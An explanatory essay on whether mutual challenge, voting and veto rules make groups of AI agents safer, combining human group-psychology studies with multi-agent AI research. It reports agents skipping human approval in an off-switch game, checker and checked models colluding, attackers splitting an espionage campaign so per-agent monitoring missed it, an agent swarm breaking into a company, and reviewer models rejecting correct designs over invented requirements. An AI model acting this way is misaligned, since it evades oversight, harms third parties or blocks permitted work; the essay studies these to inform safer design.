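# Can Mutual Challenge and Correction Make Groups of AI Agents Safe?

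## What group-level safety means and why challenge might produce it

An AI agent is a large language model (a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to produce more of it) with a role, some tools and a task, which it works through over several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes these steps as a loop in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools by running code or editing a file, observes the result, and repeats. A chatbot that answers one question and stops is not an agent in this sense. Reid and colleagues use words like "plan" to describe output that would count as planning if a person had produced it, without implying that there is a mind behind it.

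Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when one can affect what another does or knows. The link may be a message, a call from one program to another, or just a folder that both can read and write. Several copies of one model, each with its own instructions and record of the work so far, count as several agents.

Such a group is often organized like a small office. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a software team in which a project-manager agent splits a product description into pieces and assigns them as tickets. Coding agents write the pieces into a shared codebase, and each must ask another coding agent to approve the work or reject it with comments. Other groups have no manager. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 45 agents that each had a computer,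 shared one forum and received the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects and review one another's findings. A separate arbiter agent ruled on which findings counted.

Developers build groups of agents because the members can work in parallel, specialise, and together handle more material than one model can keep in view. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (August 2025) names several products that already used such groups, including Grok 4 Heavy, which runs several agents on the same task, and Claude Code, which passes sub-tasks to subordinate agents. Agents also meet without anyone planning it. *Worse Together* (2026) cites a projection that by the end of 2026 Claude Code alone will write over 20% of the public code contributions on GitHub, the main site for sharing software, and different people's agents share the queues through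 which such code passes. But when Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026, they found that hardly anyone outside coding was deliberately connecting agents to one another.

### Safe members, unsafe group

A group of AI agents is safe at the group level if what it decides and does as a whole is not harmful, whatever each member would do alone. This differs from the safety of the individual members and from accuracy, which is whether the group gets the right answer.

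Suppose five agents maintain a clinic's booking website: a coordinator, two coders, a tester and a reviewer. The clinic asks for a way to trace failed bookings and wants the outside firm that monitors the site's speed to have the data it needs. One coder makes the site log every failed booking in an internal folder, with the patient's name and the type of appointment, which is ordinary practice. The other coder gives the monitoring firm access to the same folder, which seems harmless because the folder holds only page-loading times that morning. The tester confirms that both pieces work. The reviewer reads them one after the other, finds nothing wrong with either, and approves them. The coordinator counts the approvals, judges the change safe and deploys it, and the monitoring firm starts receiving patients' names.

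Checking any one member alone would not have revealed a problem. The group was also accurate by the standard it had, since both features do what the clinic asked and every test passes. A group can also be wrong but safe, as when a reviewer rejects a good change. Most experiments on groups of agents measure accuracy, so they are evidence about safety only to the extent that the mechanism that catches errors would also catch harms.

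### The hope

Challenge is any act by which one member disputes, questions or blocks another's claim or action. Correction is a change from a wrong or harmful position to a right or harmless one that follows a challenge. In the clinic, the tester might ask who can open a folder with patients' names in it, and the second coder might then withdraw the firm's access. (Challenge can also talk a group out of a right answer. That is a change of position but no correction.)

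The simplest reason for hope is that one reviewer may catch what another misses. If three reviewers each miss one dangerous change in five, and their misses are independent, all three will miss the same change with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or less than 1%. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, an earlier report from the same team, that voting or averaging can cancel individual errors in this way. But the calculation depends on independence. Three copies of one model may well miss the same changes, and in the worst case the chance that they all miss a dangerous change stays at one in five however many copies the clinic adds.

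Another argument is that a critic can find the false step in a piece of reasoning without being able to produce better reasoning. Human organisations also separate duties so that nobody can both start a payment and approve it, which means a single fault or a single corrupted member cannot decide the outcome. Together, these arguments make it natural to expect that well-trained agents would hold each other to their guidelines through deliberation and mutual review. Shen and colleagues describe this expectation before reporting that their own agent teams behaved worse than single agents.

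Beyond office software, many of the more promising proposals for keeping advanced AI safe already have one system attack, oversee or check another, as Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. Such proposals work only while the checker and the system it checks have different objectives. If the two collude, the check fails, and Hammond and colleagues found very few studies of how well the proposals would withstand collusion.

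### Why safety may not carry over

The opposing view is that a group of safe agents is not necessarily safe. Under the heading "Alignment is Not Enough", Hammond and colleagues argue that capable agents with nearly identical objectives can produce disastrous outcomes together even when each is aligned, meaning that it acts according to the values and preferences of whoever it works for. Errors that would be tolerable in one agent can compound as others build on them. Several models that have each passed a safety evaluation can together carry out a cyberattack that someone has split into harmless-looking steps.

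William Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation thinks events have now borne this out. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), he argued that a group can lack properties all its members have, such as being easy to monitor, and can have dangerous abilities that none of them has. He cites the swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face and an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. In that campaign, hackers had Claude, Anthropic's model, divide the work into benign-looking pieces, which other Claude agents carried out, and Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch the campaign as a whole. The espionage case is good evidence that checks on individual agents can miss harm done by the group, but it is weaker evidence about groups like the clinic's, because the hackers meant harm from the start.

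The clinic's problem can be stated exactly using the model in Spera's *Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026), which treats a system as a set of capabilities and rules. A rule takes effect only when all its inputs are present at once. In the clinic, *u*₁ is "the folder holds patients' names", *u*₂ is "outsiders can open the folder", and *f* is "outsiders can read patients' names". The only rule is that *u*₁ and *u*₂ together yield *f*. An agent that can bring about only *u*₁ or only *u*₂ cannot reach *f*, but one agent of each kind can reach it together. Spera proves that three capabilities and one two-input rule are enough for this failure, and that it cannot occur when every rule has a single input.

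Spera says the phenomenon is old and that security engineers know it as the combining of privileges. Spera works for a company and has a provisional patent on the method, which is some reason to be cautious about the claims of importance. The theorem removes a guarantee but does not establish how often groups go wrong. Spera also examined 900 recorded runs from public tests of tool use and found steps with several joint inputs in 42.6% of them. This suggests that the structure is common, but not how often it leads to harm.

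*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) proves a comparable result about corrigibility, an agent's readiness to let a human intervene or switch it off. In the game, an agent can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or shut itself down. The agent is unsure how much good its action would do. The human knows, but sometimes chooses badly. Suppose the agent's estimate of the benefit follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and β measures how erratic the human is. Waiting is then at least as good as the alternatives exactly when |μ| ≤ σ²/2β, so the agent defers only if it is uncertain enough about the benefit.

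Suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, with σ and β both equal to 1, so that the threshold is 0.5. Each values its own campaign at 0.48 and the other's at −0.48. Alone, each agent waits, because waiting is worth 0.49 to it and acting is worth 0.48. When both agents are present and the firm splits the budget 40/60 if both campaigns run, both launch without asking. This is the only stable outcome in which neither agent randomizes. If an agent waits, the human might run only the other campaign, which the agent expects to lose money, so it launches its own first. If the values of the agents' actions simply add up, agents that defer alone also defer in a group of any size. Agrawal and colleagues show that small departures from addition can end this deference. However, their agents choose simultaneously and cannot communicate, so the proof does not establish whether a chance to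 object would have restored it.

The 2025 report by Reid and colleagues is therefore right that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accordingly advises those who deploy a group to test for behaviour that arises from interaction, even if each agent has already passed its own evaluation. But a group can also be safer than its members, which leaves room for challenge to help. Whether a group is safer or less safe than its members depends on how its designers arrange it, so the question has to be settled by measurement.

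### The single-agent baseline

A group's safety can be measured by comparing it with a single-agent baseline, which is the result when one copy of the same model does the whole task alone. The model has to be the same because otherwise a better model could be mistaken for a better arrangement. A single agent is also the realistic alternative, since a clinic with five copies of a model could have used just one. That agent would have seen both the log and the folder permissions, but it might still have missed the problem, and running the baseline tests whether it does.

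The comparison also has to account for effort. In Anthropic's search for security flaws, the coordinated group of agents found 266 and a set of agents working separately found 21. But the group used about 27 million tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write), compared with 6.5 million for the separate agents, and roughly half of its finds were outside the core code to which the separate agents were restricted. Within that code, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw. This may be slightly unfair to the group, since freedom to choose where to look was part of its advantage, but flaws it found by using more tokens shouldn't be credited to discussion.

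This has come up repeatedly in research on accuracy. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026), single agents consistently matched or beat groups given the same number of reasoning tokens on questions that require chaining several facts. *PACE* (2026), which gathers comparisons of this kind, shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. In one body of results, groups did better in 42% of comparisons with a single agent that answered once, but in 25% of comparisons with a single agent that answered several times and kept its most common answer.

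An agent that refuses every task does no harm but is useless, so a baseline that refuses often will look safe. Shen and colleagues therefore scored usefulness and conduct separately, and checked whether the difference in conduct remained when they excluded refusals.

### What challenge needs in order to work

A group can correct a flaw through challenge only if a member notices the problem and says so, the others weigh the objection on its merits, and the objection can change the outcome. Each step depends on the one before, so the losses multiply. If each step succeeds 80% of the time once the previous one has, the group will correct only about 41% of problems (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

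In the clinic, the danger is hard for the coders to notice because it comes from combining two pieces of work, and each coder sees only one. The tester is better placed because it has opened the log and seen the names, but its task is to report whether the features work, and they do. Groups can fail in this way to use what their members know. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then vote. Together, the agents had all the facts they needed, but the facts known to all four favoured the worse option, while facts known to only one member favoured the better one. Groups built on the strongest model, Mythos 5, chose the better option in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups built on the other models did so in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. The final votes don't show whether a member failed to see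 that its fact was decisive, withheld it, or stated it to colleagues who had already made up their minds. Each of those failures would call for a different remedy.

An agent that raises a problem may still lack the power to change the outcome. Suppose the clinic's tester writes to the others about the names, and they agree that it has a point. The coordinator has instructions to deploy once the reviewer has approved. The reviewer approved an hour ago, and the group has no rule that lets a tester's message withdraw that approval.

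## What dissent does in human groups

The clinic's tester finds a real problem, wins agreement, and still fails to stop the deployment. Since the 1950s psychologists have studied when people speak up against a group and what happens when they do. Most experiments used students who had just met, and most measured only whether people got the right answer. Two classic experiments measured how people treated a stranger. The one on obedience tested whether they would harm the stranger, and the one on bystanders tested whether they would help.

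### One person against everyone else

Asch (1956), in *Studies of Independence and Conformity*, placed one student in a group whose other members were secretly working with the experimenter. They took turns saying aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all named the same wrong line, which was off by at least three-quarters of an inch, and the student answered after hearing nearly all of them. The 123 students tested this way gave wrong answers 36.8% of the time in those rounds. Students who judged the lines without hearing anyone else were wrong less than 1% of the time.

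About a quarter of the 123 students never gave a wrong answer, and roughly another quarter gave one in eight or more of the 12 rounds. *Manufacturing Pessimism*, a critique of how social psychologists present their classic studies, argues that accounts of Asch focus on the conformity and overlook the independent answers, which were the majority. It also suggests that some students may have doubted their own eyes rather than only fearing disapproval. Both probably played a part, because errors fell by about two-thirds but did not disappear when Asch let the student write the answers down privately.

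The result has held up well. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, repeated the experiment with 202 students in Bern and found 33% wrong answers, or 25% when they paid a Swiss franc for each correct one. They also review an older experiment by Robert Baron and colleagues, in which payment reduced conformity when the task was easy and increased it when the task was hard. People who cannot work out the answer may treat the majority as evidence. Baron's experiment had only 90 participants, but it is a reason not to assume that higher stakes will make a reviewer more independent.

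A single ally greatly reduces conformity. *Opinions and Social Pressure* (Asch, 1955) describes further experiments in which a partner who gave the right answer cut the student's errors to about a quarter of their former level. A partner who was even more wrong than the majority also helped, and errors fell to 9%. So a partner could help just by breaking the unanimity, without confirming the right answer. Students lose this protection when they lose the ally. Themantic Education's *Key Study* (2016) summarises a version in which the others began with correct answers and gradually switched to wrong ones. Students stayed independent while one other person held out, and conformed more once that person no longer did.

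Minorities can also move majorities, though much less. In *Influence of a Consistent Minority*, Moscovici, Lage and Naffrechoux (1969) showed blue slides to groups of six, in which two members were working with the experimenters and called the slides green. When the two said "green" every time, the other four answered "green" 8.42% of the time. When the two said it for only 24 of the 36 slides, the other four did so 1.25% of the time. A later test of colour discrimination suggested that some members of the majority had changed where they drew the line between blue and green, and not just what they said aloud. Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) reported that a minority could even alter the afterimage people saw when a slide disappeared, but Robin Martin's attempts to replicate this in the 1990s did not support an effect specific to minorities.

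The minority in this experiment was wrong, but its consistency made it persuasive. Consistency would also have made a correct minority persuasive, so a group that learns to give way to persistent objectors gains no protection against those who are wrong.

### Refusing to do harm, and failing to prevent it

In Milgram's obedience experiments, seeing peers refuse affected volunteers much more than seeing peers obey. For *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), Milgram told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes in a memory test. The shocks were fake and the victim was an actor. Of 40 volunteers, 26 went all the way to 450 volts. In a variation he published in 1965, each volunteer worked beside two actors posing as fellow volunteers. When one actor refused to go on at 150 volts and the other at 210, only four of 40 volunteers continued to the end. When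 both actors obeyed throughout, 29 of 40 continued to the end, hardly more than the 26 who had done so alone.

There are reasons to be cautious about this result. Gina Perry found in Milgram's archive that many volunteers had doubted that the shocks were real. Jerry Burger's partial replication (2009), which stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons, included a condition in which one actor refused at 90 volts. About 63% of volunteers in that condition were willing to go past 150 volts, compared with 70% of those who had seen nobody refuse, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. One early refusal may have less effect than two later ones. Nobody has repeated Milgram's version in full, because of the same ethical concerns.

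Harm can also continue because everyone waits for someone else to act. In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) had students sit in separate rooms and talk over an intercom. The other voices each student heard were recordings, and one began to choke and ask for help, as if having an epileptic seizure. Only one microphone worked at a time, so students could not find out what the others were doing. Of the students who thought that only they could hear the victim, 85% reported the seizure before the voice cut off. The share fell to 62% when students thought one other person was listening, and to 31% when they thought four others were.

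The effect on the victim depends on whether anyone in the group acts. If each of *n* witnesses acts independently with probability *P*, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *P*)ⁿ. For five witnesses who each have a 31% chance of acting, this is 84%, no better than the 85% for a lone witness. If each of the five had been as likely to act as a lone witness, the chance would have been over 99.99%. Help from the group of five would also have come later. After 45 seconds, about half the lone witnesses had gone for help, while the calculated chance that anyone in a group of five had done so was still zero.

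The students who stayed in their rooms were worried. Many had trembling hands, and they asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané concluded that these students were still undecided about helping, and that the presence of others had made it easier to do nothing. This is diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves the others to deal with a harm that he or she would have dealt with if alone. It differs from the case of three reviewers who miss the same dangerous change, because here everyone notices the problem.

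Results from outside the laboratory are more encouraging. In *Would I Be Helped?* (2020), Richard Philpot and colleagues studied security-camera footage of 219 street conflicts in three countries. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten, and intervention was more likely when more people were present. Unlike the students in Darley and Latané's experiment, people on a street can see whether anyone else is helping. Darley and Latané noted that communication might have counteracted the effect they found.

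### Facts that only one member knows

In the cases so far, the lone member knew something that everyone could see. The problem is harder when each member holds a different piece of the answer and the facts they all share are misleading, as in Anthropic's test with two job candidates. Psychologists call this a hidden profile.

Stasser and Titus (1985), in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, asked groups of four students to choose a student president from three candidates. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every member read everything, 83% of groups chose A. In the other groups, each member read only two of A's good points but all four bad ones. The members of these groups still had all the facts between them, but only 18% of the groups chose A.

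Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to one member comes up 30% of the time, while a fact known to all four comes up 76% of the time (1 − 0.7⁴). The problem is worse because members also tend to mention facts that support the candidate they already prefer. After the discussion, Stasser and Titus's students remembered more points in favour of the winning candidate than before, although most of them had read those points at the start.

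Disagreement did not help the groups in Stasser and Titus's experiment, though the researchers had expected it to. Groups given facts meant to split them between the two weaker candidates chose the strongest, A, 12% of the time, compared with 24% for groups whose facts all favored the same candidate, a difference that could be due to chance. But handing out conflicting facts does not reliably produce conflicting opinions. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) instead asked students which of four pilots they would hire, then formed groups of three according to their answers.

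When all three members preferred the same wrong candidate, 2 of 28 groups (7%) chose the right one. When members disagreed but none of them was right, 12 of 46 groups (26%) chose the right one. When one member favoured the right candidate from the start, 26 of 42 groups (62%) chose that candidate. It made no difference whether one member disagreed with the other two or all three disagreed with one another.

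The 26% is the important figure because nobody in those groups began with the right answer. Groups with disagreement talked for about 26 minutes on average and brought up 71% of the facts, while groups without it talked for 15 minutes and brought up 54%. In one group that agreed from the start, members named the candidate they all preferred and chose that person without mentioning any facts. Disagreement seems to help by keeping people talking long enough for the missing facts to come out, much as a dissenting partner in Asch's experiments helped even when wrong. Still, about three-quarters of the groups in which people disagreed and nobody was right failed. The evidence is also limited because the comparison between 7% and 26% rests on 14 successful groups, and the experimenters could not assign students to groups entirely at random.

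Better discussion might not fix everything. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content*, which tested individuals on this kind of task, notes that people stick to a mistaken first preference even with no group to influence them. They did better when they had to list and organise all the facts about each option. This remedy is easy to apply and doesn't require anyone to have the courage to disagree with the group.

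### Objections on request

If disagreement helps even when it is wrong, a group that agrees could appoint a devil's advocate, but the psychologist Charlan Nemeth has argued for years that this is a poor substitute for real dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of Nemeth's experiments. Participants discussed how much compensation an injured person should receive and saw arguments that they believed came from the other members, but that the experimenters had written in advance. One member argued for a much higher sum than the rest. The arguments were the same for all participants, but some believed that the member was sincere and others that the experimenter had asked the member to take that position.

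People who faced the appointed critic mostly came up with more reasons for the view they already held, while those who faced a genuine dissenter thought more widely. In a second experiment (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), genuine dissent led to more and better solutions than any of three kinds of devil's advocate, including one who actually held the opinion they argued for.

Since the words were the same, the difference in the compensation experiment must come from what listeners believed about the speaker. In the Behavioral Scientist interview *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth says that one can't really argue with someone who is pretending. A sincere objector might have a reason that the others have missed, and will not drop the point when the exercise ends. An appointed devil's advocate may leave the group feeling that it has addressed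 the opposing view.

Appointed critics may still be useful. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues cite two reviews that found that devil's advocates improve group decisions. This is compatible with Nemeth's results, which compared devil's advocates with genuine dissenters. Nemeth's experiments also measured thoughts and proposed solutions, so they don't show how much a group's final decision would suffer from having an appointed critic instead of a genuine dissenter. An appointed critic is probably better than none in a group where nobody disagrees, which is the case that matters for several copies of one AI model.

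### When seeing other people's answers makes a group more confident

Sharing can also do damage when members share only their conclusions. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, asked 144 students to estimate quantities such as crime figures over several rounds. Some saw the others' answers and some did not. Those who did gave increasingly similar estimates and became more confident, but the group's combined estimate did not improve.

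Suppose four people estimate a number whose true value is 90, and answer 60, 80, 120 and 140. After seeing one another's answers, they move to 95, 98, 102 and 105. The group's average is 100 both times, so it is no more accurate, although the mean individual error has fallen from 30 to 10. The range of the first answers included the true value, but the new answers all lie above it, so their spread is less useful to an outsider. The new answers also look more trustworthy because they nearly agree.

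Other researchers dispute how general this is. *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy* (2015) calls the result surprising, because earlier work had found that feedback in the form of statistics or arguments improved accuracy. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four datasets covering 2,885 people and found that the effect depends on the combination of how the first estimates are distributed and how far a few members dominate the network. A designer would therefore need to know something about the members' errors in advance to predict whether influence will help or hurt.

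### The night before the Challenger launch

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) reconstructs the evening of 27 January 1986, when engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, tried to stop the next day's launch. Temperatures were forecast to be below freezing, and the engineers feared that the rubber seals in the rockets' joints would be too stiff to keep hot gas in. In a telephone conference with NASA, Thiokol recommended against launching with the seals colder than 53°F (12°C), the coldest they had been on any earlier flight.

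NASA managers challenged the reasoning. The seals had leaked on the 53°F flight, but they had also leaked on a flight at 75°F, and the engineers could not put a number on the added danger. Thiokol's people left the call to talk among themselves. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnie Thompson, argued their case again and then gave up when the managers stopped responding. A senior manager told the head of engineering to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Four managers made the decision, and the engineers had no vote. When Thiokol came back on the line and recommended launching, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

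Over several years, engineers and managers had found damage to the seals, analysed it, and declared it an acceptable risk, following the proper procedure each time. Vaughan calls this the normalization of deviance, and rejects the popular explanation that managers knowingly broke the rules to keep to a schedule. By January 1986 the engineers were arguing against their own earlier approvals, in an organisation that expected objections to be backed by numbers. They had noticed the danger and said so, but their objection failed because the others judged it by a standard it could not meet and because the engineers could not block the launch.

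One disaster is not enough to estimate how often overruled engineers are right, since nobody investigates the launches that go well. It does show that a final call for objections offers little protection once the objectors have lost the argument.

Many people would call this groupthink. Irving Janis popularised the term in *Victims of Groupthink* (1972) to describe the tendency of close-knit groups to seek agreement at the expense of realistic judgment. One of his cases was the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs, in which President Kennedy's advisers kept doubts to themselves and took one another's silence for consent. The idea is plausible and widely known, but the evidence for it is weak. Janis chose the failures first and then looked for the symptoms. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues point out that later studies also relied on ratings made after the outcome, when people's theories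 about good teamwork can influence what they report. Roderick Kramer (1998) re-examined the Bay of Pigs using newer records and put more weight on Kennedy's political calculations than on pressure to agree. The hidden profile experiments are better evidence that early agreement harms decisions, and the effect they show doesn't require a close-knit group.

### What depends on being human

Some of these results depend on motives that an AI agent may not have. Macmillan's *How Others Influence Our Behavior*, a textbook chapter, attributes Asch's result to the desire for approval, and students did make fewer errors when they wrote their answers privately. Yet Franzen and Mader found that scores on a need-for-approval questionnaire barely predicted conformity, so even among people the motive explains less than one might expect. Darley and Latané's students worried about making fools of themselves,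 and Thiokol's engineers were contradicting their bosses and their company's main customer. An agent has no career to protect, so if fear were the only obstacle, groups of agents should find dissent easy.

The other causes do not depend on fear. A fact that only one member knows will come up less often than a fact that all of them know, unless each member reports everything. This may be why AI agents also do badly on hidden profile tasks. An average does not become more accurate when the estimates merely move closer together. An agent that cannot check an answer has reason to treat a majority as evidence, and an agent that believes another is handling a problem has reason not to act. The engineers' lack of a vote would have mattered just as much if they had been AI agents.

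Nemeth's result is the hardest to apply to AI agents, because it depends on whether listeners believe that an objector is sincere, and it isn't clear what would make one AI agent believe that of another. Language models could also reproduce human deference without human motives such as fear, because they learn from text written by people who defer to majorities and bosses.

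## Independent votes, vetoes and shared errors

If language models have picked up deference from human text, one protection is to keep agents from seeing one another's answers. Each member judges the case alone, and a fixed rule turns the votes into a decision. In *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (2026), a panel of six models wrongly flagged 21.6% of harmless items when the members voted alone, and 100% after they read a mistaken message from a peer. Discussion may add what a vote lacks, such as facts that only one member knows, but separate voting is the simplest arrangement and the easiest to analyse.

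### When a majority beats its members

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority can be far more reliable than the people who make it up. The theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. It has two conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) sets out. Every voter must have the same probability *p* of being right, with *p* above one half, and whether one voter is right must be independent of whether the others are. For an odd number *n* of voters, the chance that the majority is right is then

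P = Σ C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*,

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*. P rises with *n* and approaches 1.

If five independent agents are each right 70% of the time, exactly three of them are right in 30.9% of cases, exactly four in 36.0% and all five in 16.8%, so the majority is right about 84% of the time. With nine agents, the figure is 90%. By the same theorem, if each agent is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five is right 32% of the time, and adding members lowers that figure further.

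### Letting one member stop an action

A majority vote treats wrongly blocking an action and wrongly approving one alike, but the two mistakes are rarely equally harmful. If the clinic's reviewers block a harmless change to the booking site, the clinic loses an afternoon, but if they approve a change that exposes patients' names, nobody can undo the exposure. A designer might therefore let a minority, or even a single member, stop an action.

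Suppose five agents independently check each action, and each notices 60% of hazards and raises a false alarm on 5% of harmless actions. If any one agent can veto an action, the group misses a hazard only when all five agents miss it, about 1% of the time (0.4⁵). But the group also blocks about 23% of harmless actions (1 − 0.95⁵), because a single false alarm is enough to stop one.

| Votes needed to stop an action | Hazards caught | Harmless actions stopped |
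|---|---|---|
| 1 (any member has a veto) | 99.0% | 22.6% |
| 2 | 91.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 (majority) | 68.3% | 0.1% |

The best rule depends on how common hazards are. If one action in 100 is hazardous, then over 1,000 actions, lowering the threshold from three votes to two catches about 2.3 more hazards and causes 21 more needless stops, or about nine for each extra hazard caught. Lowering it from two to one catches 0.8 more hazards and causes about 200 more needless stops, or some 260 for each extra hazard caught. That may still be worthwhile for protecting patients' records, but only about 4% of the stops would then involve real hazards, and whoever handles them might start approving the stopped actions without checking. All of this assumes honest members, since a dishonest one with a veto could block everything.

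Some designs already use such rules. *Executor-Side Progressive Risk-Gated Actuation for Agentic AI in Wireless Supervisory Control* (2026) describes a radio network controller that rejects an action if there is any veto and sends unclear votes to a human. The juries in *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) accept a piece of code only if they are unanimous.

Experiments suggest that the right voting threshold depends on whether members tend to accept too much or reject too much. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 language models judge feedback on students' faulty programs. The models accepted far too much, and most caught fewer than a quarter of the invalid comments. A majority vote caught 19.2%. Letting any four of the 14 reject a comment raised this to 30.9%, while the panel still accepted 95.5% of the valid ones. But a veto helps little when few members object, and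 more than two-thirds of the invalid comments still got through.

Models reviewing hardware designs mostly made the opposite mistake. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), 12 models rejected correct designs 325 times, often because they invented requirements that the specification did not contain, and missed bugs 59 times. If any one of these models could veto a design, the panel would block many correct designs.

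Most of this evidence is about correctness. *AgentTrust* (2026) is closer to safety because it tests whether a checker stops dangerous actions that an agent tries to take with its tools. A set of fixed rules blocked some actions, and a language model could then block any that the rules let through. Adding the model cut missed attacks about tenfold but raised false alarms from 2.3% to 9.0% on one set of tests and from 2.1% to 4.8% on another. A second veto should have roughly these effects, and it probably helped that the rules and the model miss different things.

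Repeated readings by the same model catch fewer defects than independent readings would. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), one reading blocked 10.7% of defective code. Eight separate readings, any of which could block the code, blocked 30.0% of defective code but also flagged 16.0% of correct code. If the eight readings had missed defects independently, they would have blocked about 60% of the defective code.

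### How much a correlated vote is worth

Separate voting keeps members from influencing one another, but it does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes the remaining dependence to common causes, such as shared evidence or a shared way of looking at a problem. For example, a witness who lies convincingly can mislead jurors who have never met. Copies of one model share the same training, and agents in one group often share instructions as well.

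Let *r* be the correlation between members' errors. It is 0 if one member's error reveals nothing about another's, and 1 if they always err together. The effective number of voters, meaning the number of independent voters who would be worth as much as the actual group, is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Nine agents with a correlation of *r* = 0.5 are equivalent to 9/5 = 1.8 independent voters. Adding more agents never raises this effective number above 1/*r*, which is two here. *Odds Law* (2026) points out that at a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand members are equivalent to no more than about ten independent voters.

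The formula comes from the variance of the share of correct votes across cases, so it does not directly give the chance that the majority is right. Suppose four cases in five are straightforward and each agent gets them right 85% of the time, while the fifth is misleading and each agent gets it right 10% of the time. Each agent is then right 70% of the time overall, as in the first example, but a majority of five is right only 78% of the time instead of 84%. A million agents would reach only 80%, because the majority would be wrong on every misleading case. *Odds Law* proves more generally that as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of cases in which each member is more likely to be wrong than right.

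For safety it matters most how often everybody misses the same hazard. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write this out for two checkers that miss a problem with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂. The chance that both miss it is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If two reviewers at the clinic each miss one dangerous change in five, both will miss the same change 4% of the time when their errors are independent and 12% of the time when their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

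For three or more members, the correlation between pairs doesn't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose reviewers A, B and C each miss two of four hazards. In one panel, everyone catches the first hazard, and a different pair misses each of the other three. In another panel, all three miss the first hazard, and a different reviewer misses each of the others. Any two reviewers share exactly one miss in both panels, so the correlations are identical. A rule that lets any one reviewer veto catches all four hazards in the first panel and three in the second, while majority vote catches one in the first and three in the second. A developer who knows only the correlations can't tell which panel or which rule to choose.

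Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often every model in a group fails on the same question. On a set of mathematics problems, 67 models were all wrong 5.2% of the time, more than twice the 2.1% that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. This result rests on just 17 problems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. On 79 graduate-level science questions, at least one model picked the right answer every time when given a list of options, but all of them failed on ten questions when they had to write their own answers. Lucky guesses on multiple-choice tests can therefore hide questions that no model in a panel can answer.

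### How often models make the same mistake

Copies of one model behave very similarly. Anthropic calls its agents "low variance", meaning that they often do the same thing where people would do different things. In an early version of a game-building experiment, 18 of 30 agents named their code branch "mvp-game-loop". Agents in a writing workshop, given no guidance on subject matter, repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When each agent in a swarm had to create something impressive, over half built one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects hit similar failures even though they could talk to one another.

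Most of these shared choices, such as similar titles, are harmless. But the same tendency did damage when agents had to share a system with limited bandwidth. They all began sending requests up to 30 times a second, and in one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117. Anthropic expects more variety outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and will not all be Claude.

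Asking one model several times therefore adds little. *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026) used models to predict how individual people would vote. Claude gave the same answer in all five runs for more than 99% of the people, and Llama, Meta's model, did so for 84% to 90%. For the groups the models represented worst, five runs were no more accurate than one. Giving copies of a model different material may help. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) had one model classify speakers at council meetings under three setups, which differed in the examples or surrounding text provided. The majority answer was right 87.7% of the time, more often than the answer from any single setup.

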